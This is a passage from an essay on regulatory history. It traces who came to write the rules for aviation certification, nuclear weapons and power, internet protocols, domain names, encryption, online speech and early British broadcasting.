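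The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the agency limited MAX production to 38 a month. It began to relax these controls in 2025. It renewed Boeing's authority to run its certification unit for three years from June, and from 29 September it let Boeing's staff issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with FAA inspectors. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. The authority Boeing regained in September covers whether a finished aeroplane matches its approved design. The 2020 Act's limits on delegating judgements about the design itself still apply.

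## Case history: nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear technology began as state property, unlike radio, the telephone and aviation, which private builders had running before the state wrote many rules for them. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worked under military secrecy rules they had not written. When the war ended, the physicists had almost no control over the rules, and in the autumn of 1945 they began trying to gain some.

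### The scientists' campaign

War Department lawyers had already drafted a peacetime law, the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a commission with sole custody of all fissionable material, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could in some circumstances have held the commission's two most powerful posts. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* gives the proposed penalty for security violations as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. President Truman endorsed the bill on 3 October, and Representative Andrew May, one of its sponsors, allowed a single day of hearings.

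The bill divided the project's leaders from its staff. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, found it acceptable. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had put up with military control during the war and wanted to exchange results freely again. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, where staff were deeply loyal to Oppenheimer. "There is no unanimity of opinion here yet," the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group on 16 October. By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

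The physicists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The science writer Garisto points out that the army had made this possible by gathering physicists in a few laboratories and connecting them as never before. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the main federation of industrial unions took their side, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May gave way and held a second day of hearings. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman dropped it before the end of November.

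After helping to block one bill, the scientists helped to draft the next. Senator Brien McMahon chaired a new committee, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, and introduced the bill in December. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put all nuclear development, military and civil, under an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time civilians. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, secured only a Military Liaison Committee that could advise the commission but not overrule it.

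The scientists had much less success in securing openness. After a spying case in February 1946, Congress added strict secrecy rules to the Atomic Energy Act. The National WWII Museum concludes that the Act relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge, while The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says its heavy-handed punishments thwarted some of the scientists' goals. The second account is more convincing, since the Act allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States.

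### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The McMahon Act gave scientists a standing role through the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee about a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful. The eight members who met on 29 and 30 October all opposed a crash programme to build one. The majority wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

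The commissioners referred the question to the president as one they could not finally resolve themselves, according to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

The scientists were divided again, as Lawrence and Edward Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb. But secrecy was probably the bigger difference from 1945, when the physicists had taken their case to newspapers and women's clubs. In 1949 they argued mostly in private, under secrecy rules in the law they had campaigned for, and Fermi and Rabi could only ask the president to tell the public that starting such a programme was wrong. An open debate might have ended the same way, because the Soviet test had frightened many Americans. Still, an advisory committee has none of the four powers over rules, and can influence their use only if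 those who hold them choose to listen.

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the next spring on his past communist associations and his advice about the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed testimony in which the commission's counsel asked him whether a statement he had signed opposed only a crash programme. "No," he answered. "It opposed the program." In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him, which shut the best known of the scientists out of the civilian agency they had lobbied for in 1945. The majority opinion cited his character and associations and did not rely on his advice, but other advisers had seen lawyers question him about it under oath.

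### An industry that needed coaxing

The 1946 Act barred private companies from nuclear power. Congress reversed this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's official history, attributes the change mainly to officials' fear of falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. The new law required the AEC to continue its weapons work, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Like the air law of 1926, it made one body responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry.

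The government wanted a nuclear power industry more than companies wanted to build one. Nuclear plants would cost far more to build than coal plants, with little prospect of quick profits. The AEC offered companies research in its laboratories, subsidies and seven years of free use of government-owned fuel. Some members of Congress thought this was too slow, and their 1956 bill to have the government build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed. The commission therefore needed private projects as evidence of progress, and one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

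In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, nevertheless told Congress in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commission granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, and it refused to show Michigan's governor the experts' report. (In 1966 a cooling fault melted two of the reactor's fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.)

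The companies could block nuclear plants by refusing to build them, a power much like Jon Postel's over the root servers. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, and in 1957 General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more insurance. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover that August.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit permit, attached conditions. The Act made the expert panel a statutory body, opened its licensing reports to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but wanted the insurance. The industry got what it had asked for, but its future opponents also gained hearings where they could challenge reactors, which they were slow to use. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change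 and Changing Regulation*, count one contested hearing with a major intervention in 1966 and nine in 1970.

### How the commission lost its authority

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The new reactors were several times larger than any in operation. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a task force reported in 1967 that in an accident the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building around it. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if a pipe breaks.

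Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971 on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. When they let the cooling water escape and injected the emergency supply, steam pressure forced about 90 per cent of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was worrying but inconclusive. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the result quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and in June 1971 issued interim safety criteria, hoping to settle the matter before a public debate could delay licences.

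News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the criteria as vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The commission agreed to hold hearings on a single rule for all plants. They opened in early 1972, lasted 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made only small changes to the criteria, but the opponents put the disagreements among the commission's own experts on the front pages.

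Courts did more to change the AEC's obligations. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC's rules relied on other agencies' assessments, raised environmental questions at a hearing only if a party did, and put off any such review until March 1971. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission had to examine environmental costs itself at every stage and could not "sit back, like an umpire."

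The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal the ruling. That October, he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling delayed the licensing decisions then pending by about two years.

Delay had already proved effective against utilities. Nuclear plants return warm water to rivers and lakes, which can harm fish, but the AEC had argued, with support from the courts, that its authority covered only radiation. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. They gave in when lawsuits and postponements cost them more than the towers would, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters had cooling systems.

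The industry was larger than ever, and Callander's theory predicts that its size should have protected it. But a utility spent most of its money on a plant before it had permission to run it. Gratton and Lee describe how a firm can use an investment to make a future rule too expensive for voters, but here each month of delay in licensing hurt a firm that had already invested.

By 1974 both critics and supporters of nuclear power had reasons to break up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Critics objected that it regulated the same industry it promoted, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congress gave promotion to one new agency and safety regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Utilities placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978, before any serious accident at a commercial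 plant had turned the public against nuclear power. Rising construction costs and changing licensing requirements both contributed to the halt in orders.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. About 144,000 people left their homes over five days. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

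A commission appointed by President Carter found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices. The NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. It also required each utility to prepare an evacuation plan with state and local authorities, which gave governors a way to block a finished plant. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it. When Massachusetts tried to block the Seabrook plant the same way, just across the border in New Hampshire, the NRC changed its rule to accept plans written by the utility.

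The utilities also responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO inspects plants, grades them and circulates lessons from malfunctions. Its strongest sanction is embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where the chief executives see the industry's plants ranked from best to worst.

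In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a remarkable improvement in safety. He argues that after Three Mile Island every utility knew an accident at the worst-run plant could close the best-run one, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. Most utilities were also local monopolies, so they could admit faults to each other without losing customers. Few industries have both this shared risk and this protection from competition.

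Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed senior management at the company, whose chief executive and president left the following year. INPO had known what was wrong, but ignoring its advice had serious consequences only after the NRC acted. The threat of stricter regulation had also been present from the start. According to a National Academies report, the NRC considered tighter rules on how utilities managed their plants in the early 1980s, while the industry was organising its own programmes.

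The preemption model predicts that firms will do more voluntarily when a campaign for a law becomes more likely, and the utilities did. INPO did not prevent public regulation, since the NRC was tightening its rules in the same years, but INPO did take over in some areas. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the NRC gave way to industry pressure and left safety to the companies. It cites an NRC commissioner's remark in 1985 that the agency saw about an even chance of another severe accident within twenty years. None happened, which supports Rees only weakly, because the estimate also implied about an even chance of no accident.

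By the 1990s the companies were complaining about the NRC's inspectors instead. In a 1994 report commissioned by the industry, the consultants Towers Perrin called the agency's policies a "serious threat" to nuclear energy and found that 41 per cent of surveyed plant employees had reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. Congress pressed for change, and in 2000 the NRC adopted an inspection system that relied more on measured performance and gave operators more freedom in how to achieve it.

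Two decades after the accident, the industry had regained influence over how rules applied, which fits Bernstein's theory, but the record is more mixed than the theory suggests. In 1997 congressional auditors criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants, so people outside the industry also had reason to want performance measures.

### The licensing changes of 2025 and 2026

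Support for easier licensing grew in both parties after 2010, as new companies proposed smaller reactors that did not fit rules written for large ones. The ADVANCE Act, signed by President Biden in 2024, required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and cut its staff. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* reports that the committee in charge of the review would include the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

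ProPublica, using internal documents, reports that leaders of nuclear companies received drafts of President Trump's nuclear orders and could suggest edits. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, the first such firing in the agency's history, and by early 2026 more than 400 NRC employees had left. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who entered government through DOGE, told Energy Department staff to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". He also handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor start-up, at the NRC's offices while Valar was suing to escape the agency's authority. Sludge's *DOGE Operative Behind Nuclear Safety Rollbacks Sat on Industry-Backed VC Board* (2026) found that another DOGE appointee working on NRC reform had kept his seat on the board of a venture fund whose investors included nuclear companies.

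The Energy Department also set up a pilot programme in which it, rather than the NRC, authorises privately built test reactors. It rewrote its rules for these reactors and, according to ProPublica, gave the companies the new rules before the public saw them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the new rules sharply cut security and environmental requirements.

By the autumn of 2026 the NRC was finishing its own rules, and three of them touch on the earlier disputes:

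- Applicants may now use test data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors. E&E News' *Trump’s nuclear policy favors startups, widening industry rifts* had described the 2025 order as stopping the NRC from revisiting designs those departments had approved. The final rule is milder. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) says that applicants must still show compliance and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.
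- Contested hearings, where opponents fought the AEC, now have fixed schedules. The NRC aims to complete most within about a year and the simplest in six months, and they will run alongside the staff's technical review instead of after it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC set aside in 1956, will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The Detroit breeder would still have qualified for review.

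In July the NRC had also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation.

Builders can evidently regain influence half a century after losing it, but different builders benefited this time. The ten developers that the Energy Department first chose for its pilot programme were small firms and start-ups. They did not include Westinghouse or GE Hitachi, successors to the companies that built the first commercial fleet. Physicists had no role comparable to the one they had in 1945. The White House took much of the independent regulatory commission's power and shared some of it with companies it favoured.

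Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence that industry wanted this shift and worked for it is more direct than the Olney letter, but it is harder to show that the companies caused it. The president had his own aims, including electricity for AI data centres, and investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen were his political allies and also held nuclear stakes. Whether policy has moved away from the public interest is also disputed. Longstreth and colleagues, who work for a group that favours nuclear innovation, themselves recommended a narrower role for the expert committee, but they warn that sweeping change could damage public trust in the industry.

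Established utilities have the most to lose if that happens. They are still exposed to each other's accidents, and now also to accidents at start-ups whose test reactors run outside the NRC's direct oversight.

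## Case history: the internet

The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. Unlike the army in the Manhattan Project, it let the engineers write and publish the protocols, the technical rules that allow different computers to exchange data. The engineers still draft these rules. In 1998 the US government took charge of the domain name system, and in 2016 it handed its last formal role in that system to a private body. Legislatures and courts decide what people and companies may do online, and for about twenty years those in the US mostly decided as the builders wanted.

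### Protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's core protocols. Anyone can join its working groups. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) counts participants as individuals, whatever company or government employs them. In 1992 David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, told a meeting that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

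Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how IETF working groups reach rough consensus. If a group has to choose a data format, the chair asks whether anyone cannot live with the first option, and why. If an engineer replies that it will fail on slow connections, the group must either fix the problem or explain why the flaw is worth accepting. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects, and the engineer can appeal. Five supporters can prevail over a hundred opponents who have no good technical objection. At meetings the chair may ask each side to hum, to gauge opinion without counting votes. Resnick complains that many groups have slipped into letting the majority win.

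"Running code" means that engineers have to build what a specification describes. According to *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020), a specification can become a full Internet Standard only after several implementations of it have worked with each other.

The IETF controls the drafting of its standards, but the companies that make browsers, phones and routers decide whether to use them. Engineers tell people who expect enforcement that "there are no standards police", a stock reply that Nottingham (2024) took as the title of *There Are No Standards Police*. Nottingham, who has long chaired an IETF group, thinks a company's refusal to adopt a standard is the purest form of power in internet standards. For example, the IETF's chat protocol, XMPP, could let customers of different services message each other, as they can by email. Many of the largest services that used it shut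 the others out, according to the RFC Editor's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a document in the IETF's own series.

Cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, had a similar history. Netscape put them in its browser in 1994 without asking a standards body. IETF reviewers then noticed that advertisers could use them to follow people from site to site. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* suggests that earlier review could have fixed the flaw before cookies spread. That is optimistic, because when the IETF published a standard in 1997 that required browsers to block such tracking by default, the leading browser makers ignored it.

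Most of the engineers now work for large firms. Alvestrand was at Cisco when he wrote the mission statement, and Resnick was at Qualcomm. The internet governance researcher ten Oever describes the standards bodies as open to everyone but dominated by the corporations that own the infrastructure. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that a few organisations supply much of the participation at the World Wide Web Consortium, a separate body. Large companies can more easily fund the staff time and travel that participation requires. They have reason to do so, because products that cannot connect are worth less to all of them, and the consensus rule protects each from having a rival's design imposed on it.

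Governments have had little to gain from taking over a body whose documents bind no one. They can more easily regulate companies directly. For example, the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires dominant messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask. According to the RFC Editor's document, if engineers do not supply specifications for such laws, regulators will find them elsewhere.

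### Jon Postel and the root

Someone had to be in charge of names. ARPANET sites at first took numbers in the order they connected, and each site kept its own list of names for the others. *The problem of future users* (Malcic 2016) traces how engineers replaced those lists with the domain name system in the early 1980s. Clark advised them to plan for perhaps 25,000 computers. Postel and a colleague defined a domain as "a region of jurisdiction for name assignment", so the design included a hierarchy of authority from the start.

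The root zone is a small file at the top of the domain name system that lists the computers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. A computer looking for example.com asks a root server which machines handle .com, then asks one of those for the address. Almost nobody can reach a top-level domain that isn't in the file, so whoever edits it decides which top-level domains exist and who can sell names in them.

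Postel proposed a "numbering czar" for the ARPANET in 1972, when he was a graduate student, and then did the job himself. Mitchell, Bradner and Claffy write in *In whose domain* that the early internet left such work informally in "trusted hands". Postel's office, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), set policy for the root under a Defense Department contract with the University of Southern California. Network Solutions ran the main root server and registered .com names under a contract with the National Science Foundation. From 1995 the company could charge $50 a year for a name, which made control of the root worth a great deal of money.

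The engineers tried to settle the matter themselves. In 1996 Postel proposed a process for creating new domains, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the engineers' work, helped assemble a committee. The committee's 1997 plan, summarised in the Berkman Center's *The Formation of ICANN*, would have added seven top-level domains and made .com, .org and .net shared resources under a non-profit corporation in Geneva. Gilmore, who took part, says almost a hundred companies signed up to sell names and had a working registry. But the plan had many opponents. In July 1997 the Commerce Department opened its own consultation. Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky, in *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*, interpret this as the department bypassing the committee to assert control. Brian Carpenter, who led the engineers' architecture board, visited Magaziner that December to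 argue for an international arrangement, but "of course, he ignored us," Carpenter wrote later.

A lawsuit had already exposed how weak the engineers' legal position was. In March 1997 a company asked Network Solutions to add some 530 new domains to the root, and sued when it refused. Network Solutions said it took instructions from Postel's office, which replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create domains without a consensus in the internet community. In June the National Science Foundation told Network Solutions to add nothing, and Network Solutions obeyed. The people who ran the servers saw things differently. Vixie (1997), in *eDNS*, a message to network operators from that May, called IANA the owner of the root. In June the Boston Globe (1997) noted that the servers' managers could point them at another computer.

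On 28 January 1998, two days before the White House published its own plan for managing domain names, Jon Postel emailed the root server operators outside the government and asked them to copy the root file from his machine instead of from Network Solutions'. Eight of the twelve servers that copied the file switched. The two files were identical, but Postel could now have added top-level domains on those servers without the company's help. Paul Vixie, who ran one of them, arranged for someone to look after his children in case the police arrested him.

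Magaziner telephoned, and on 3 February Postel reversed the change. Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, complained that "this was undertaken without consultation with the United States government", according to an Associated Press report reprinted in *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003). Magaziner later said he had warned of criminal charges, though it is unclear what law Postel would have broken.

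Postel told the press that his request to the root server operators had been a test. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, notes that the original email never used the word and described "a small step" towards the day when IANA would edit and publish the root itself. Magaziner also told Simon, on tape, that Postel had suggested calling it a test to save face. Crocker, an engineer who defended Postel in the same exchange as Simon, asked how anyone could take over something he had always been responsible for. The email supports Simon on the motive, but Crocker's point explains why eight operators, who believed Postel already had the authority, complied without a legal order.

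His power to block the government's plan depended on a threat he probably did not want to carry out. If he had held firm, the servers run by government agencies would have kept following Network Solutions, and the internet could have ended up with two conflicting lists of names. He also worked under a government contract at a university that was tired of the controversy.

### ICANN and the handover of 2016

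In an account that ICANN published about twenty years later, Magaziner describes several problems that arose in a single week. The Defense Department's research agency said it would not renew IANA's contract, and the university's president wanted to escape the lawsuits. Government lawyers described more than fifty cases around the world that challenged the way the internet was run. Over 100 companies told him they would not invest further without more predictable arrangements. That Sunday he sketched a plan for a private, non-profit organisation.

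The story is a little too neat. He dates the week to January 1996 and has Network Solutions working for the Commerce Department, which took over its contract only in 1998. But the lawsuits did happen, and the pressure from companies resembles Spar's account of pioneers who ask the state to end a disorder. Here, though, most of the companies asking had arrived after the pioneers, who thought they could manage without the state.

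The White House's first plan, the Green Paper, would have let Network Solutions keep .com. Postel's office still opened its formal comments by commending the government, according to the copy in Mayo's *Jon Postel's response to the Green Paper* (1998). Others objected, and in June the Commerce Department issued a policy statement inviting a new non-profit corporation to take over the whole system. Postel submitted a draft for this body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), on 2 October. He was due to become its chief technology officer, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, but died two weeks later after heart surgery.

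ICANN absorbed Postel's office, so some of the same people kept applying the rules. But a board now wrote them, and engineers were one interest among several on it, alongside name sellers and businesses. Individual users had no formal place in ICANN's first structure. The US government kept a veto, because Network Solutions now needed its written approval to change the root. The government rarely used this power openly. In 2005, after complaints from conservative groups, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011.

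The department had meant to withdraw by 2000 but stayed 16 years longer. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, it announced that it would withdraw, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Its officials understated their remaining role by calling it clerical, since they could also have given the contract to someone other than ICANN. One of the community's planning groups, on accountability, held 209 public meetings. Two days before the handover was due, four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block it after a hearing of about an hour, and the contract expired on 30 September 2016.

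This is an unusual case of a state giving up a power it had taken, but the power did not return to the people who had lost it. ICANN now answers to an assembly of registries, businesses, technical groups, users and governments. The IETF's own numbers had never been in dispute, and in 2015 it told the planners that it needed no new organisation to manage them.

### The fight over encryption

The builders did much better in the 1990s when governments tried to control encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found a key in eight days by using spare computers to try the possibilities. The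 programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for secure telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves and listen to calls. AT&T agreed to use the chip. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, found a way to evade the surveillance. Each chip sent a data field that identified it to investigators, and the chip at the other end checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until a false one passed, usually within an hour or so.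 The caller could then use the government's strong cipher without giving investigators a usable key. Few customers bought devices with the chip.

The administration next offered to relax export limits for companies that deposited keys with approved third parties. Software firms refused to give up foreign sales and lobbied Congress. The IETF's leaders published a statement, numbered 1984, against limits on key length and compulsory access. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued for the right to publish his encryption code without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 on free speech grounds but agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

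Encryption differed from the root mainly in having no central point to control. Magaziner could reverse Postel's change by telephoning one man, whereas anyone with a textbook could write an encryption program, including people outside the United States. The builders were also united. Network Solutions gained when the engineers lost the root, but unrestricted encryption suited the engineers' principles, increased the companies' revenue and protected the customers' privacy. The government was divided, because its plans for online commerce depended on secure payments.

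Around the same time, American law enforcement agencies asked the IETF for a standard way to tap calls that passed between the telephone network and the internet, and the engineers declined. APNIC's *Digital sovereignty and standards* (2024), a commentary on the Asia-Pacific address registry's blog, describes the refusal as principled but allows that a liberal bias may have played a part. The refusal only prevented an IETF standard. Cisco published a wiretapping design for its equipment in 2004, and the next year the FCC extended the telephone wiretap law to broadband providers.

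The state's defeat on encryption was not complete or permanent either. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2013 that the National Security Agency had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after reports that the British government had secretly ordered access. A government can put pressure on a large company that runs an encrypted service more easily than it can control a published algorithm, which has no central operator.

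### Speech, platforms and children

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. Civil liberties groups, libraries and companies including Microsoft and Apple sued, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck those provisions down. The government had relied on broadcasting law, but the justices found that the reasons for regulating radio did not apply to a medium on which anyone could publish. One of those reasons was the scarcity of frequencies, which the Court had accepted in 1943 when it ruled against the radio networks.

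The ruling left in place another part of the same law, Section 230, which protected online companies even more. In 1995 a New York court had found that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, which made it safer for a service to moderate nothing. To remove that penalty, two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a clause that bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone falsely writes on a website that a plumber steals from customers, the plumber can sue the writer but not the site. If a newspaper printed the same accusation in a letter, the plumber could sue the newspaper too. In 1997 a federal appeals court extended Section 230's protection to services that knew a post was false and left it up.

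Congress wrote Section 230 and judges interpreted it, so the state formally controlled the rules, but it left each company free to write and enforce its own rules about speech. This benefited the companies, but it also let small sites host discussion without a legal department, so the industry's gains alone are not enough to show regulatory capture.

Governments abroad began to take this power back, followed by some American states:

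- The European Union's data protection law has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6 per cent.
- Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has required sites that carry pornography to check visitors' ages since July 2025.
- Australia has required major social networks to keep under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025.
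- Texas required age checks on pornography sites, and the Supreme Court upheld its law in June 2025. In 1997 the court had doubted that most sites could afford such checks.

By then the platforms were among the largest companies in the world. Callander expects size to protect an industry, but he also considers where its supporters live. Most of the platforms are American, with fewer employees and shareholders to defend them in Europe or Australia, and their legal protection has lasted longest in the United States, under Section 230.

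American juries have recently held technology companies liable despite Section 230. Because that law covers what users post, a young woman in Los Angeles sued Meta and YouTube over the design of their services, which she said had addicted her as a child. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), a trivial sum for either company, but many other families have brought similar claims. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and so did YouTube.

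Even some of Meta's critics are uneasy about the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people to think about what they are applauding. The legal difficulty is that design and content are hard to separate, since an endless feed of dull posts wouldn't be addictive. If the appeal judges decide that the claim is really about the posts, Section 230 should defeat it. If they uphold the verdict, courts will have narrowed the companies' protection without Congress changing the law.

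## The same technology under different governments

Section 230 protects a website in California but has no force in Germany or Australia, where people use the same software. Most of the histories so far are American, and one country's history cannot separate the effects of a technology from the effects of its government. Britain did not have private radio networks in the 1920s, so radio does not by its nature lead to them. If different people make the rules for the same technology in different countries, the technology alone did not decide who would make them. The technology may well be the reason, however, when very different governments arrive at the same arrangement.

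### How British manufacturers gave up the BBC

The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required a Post Office licence to operate a transmitter or even a receiver in Britain. The Post Office could refuse a licence, whereas Hoover had to license every qualified applicant in the United States. In 1920 British officials made Marconi's company stop broadcasting speech and music from Chelmsford (Ronald Coase, *British Broadcasting*, 1950).

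By the spring of 1922 more than twenty manufacturers wanted to broadcast in Britain, because American stations had created a market for receivers. The Post Office called them together on 18 May. Coase concluded that officials favoured a single company because choosing among the applicants would have led the losers to accuse them of favouritism. But *Marconi Proposes* (Prosser, 2018) uses a shorthand transcript of the meeting to trace the idea to Godfrey Isaacs, Marconi's managing director. Isaacs proposed one jointly owned body to run every station, and said he would make Marconi's patents available only to a single scheme.

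The builders raised the idea of a monopoly, and Marconi could block the alternatives, but the Post Office's preference also mattered. The manufacturers later split into two groups that were ready to run separate services, and at a 1923 inquiry, one of their representatives agreed that the Post Office had thrust the single company on them.

The British Broadcasting Company began transmitting in November 1922. Only British manufacturers could own shares, and dividends could not exceed 7 per cent. The manufacturers expected to profit from selling receivers. Listeners had to use sets made by members, and the company received a royalty on each set and half of the listener's ten-shilling licence fee. Many people built their own sets instead, often from foreign parts. When the government offered them a special licence in October 1923, with no penalty for past use, licences rose from 180,000 to 414,000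 in ten days. The royalties and the ban on foreign sets ended in 1924. After that, licence fees paid for almost all of the service the manufacturers were running.

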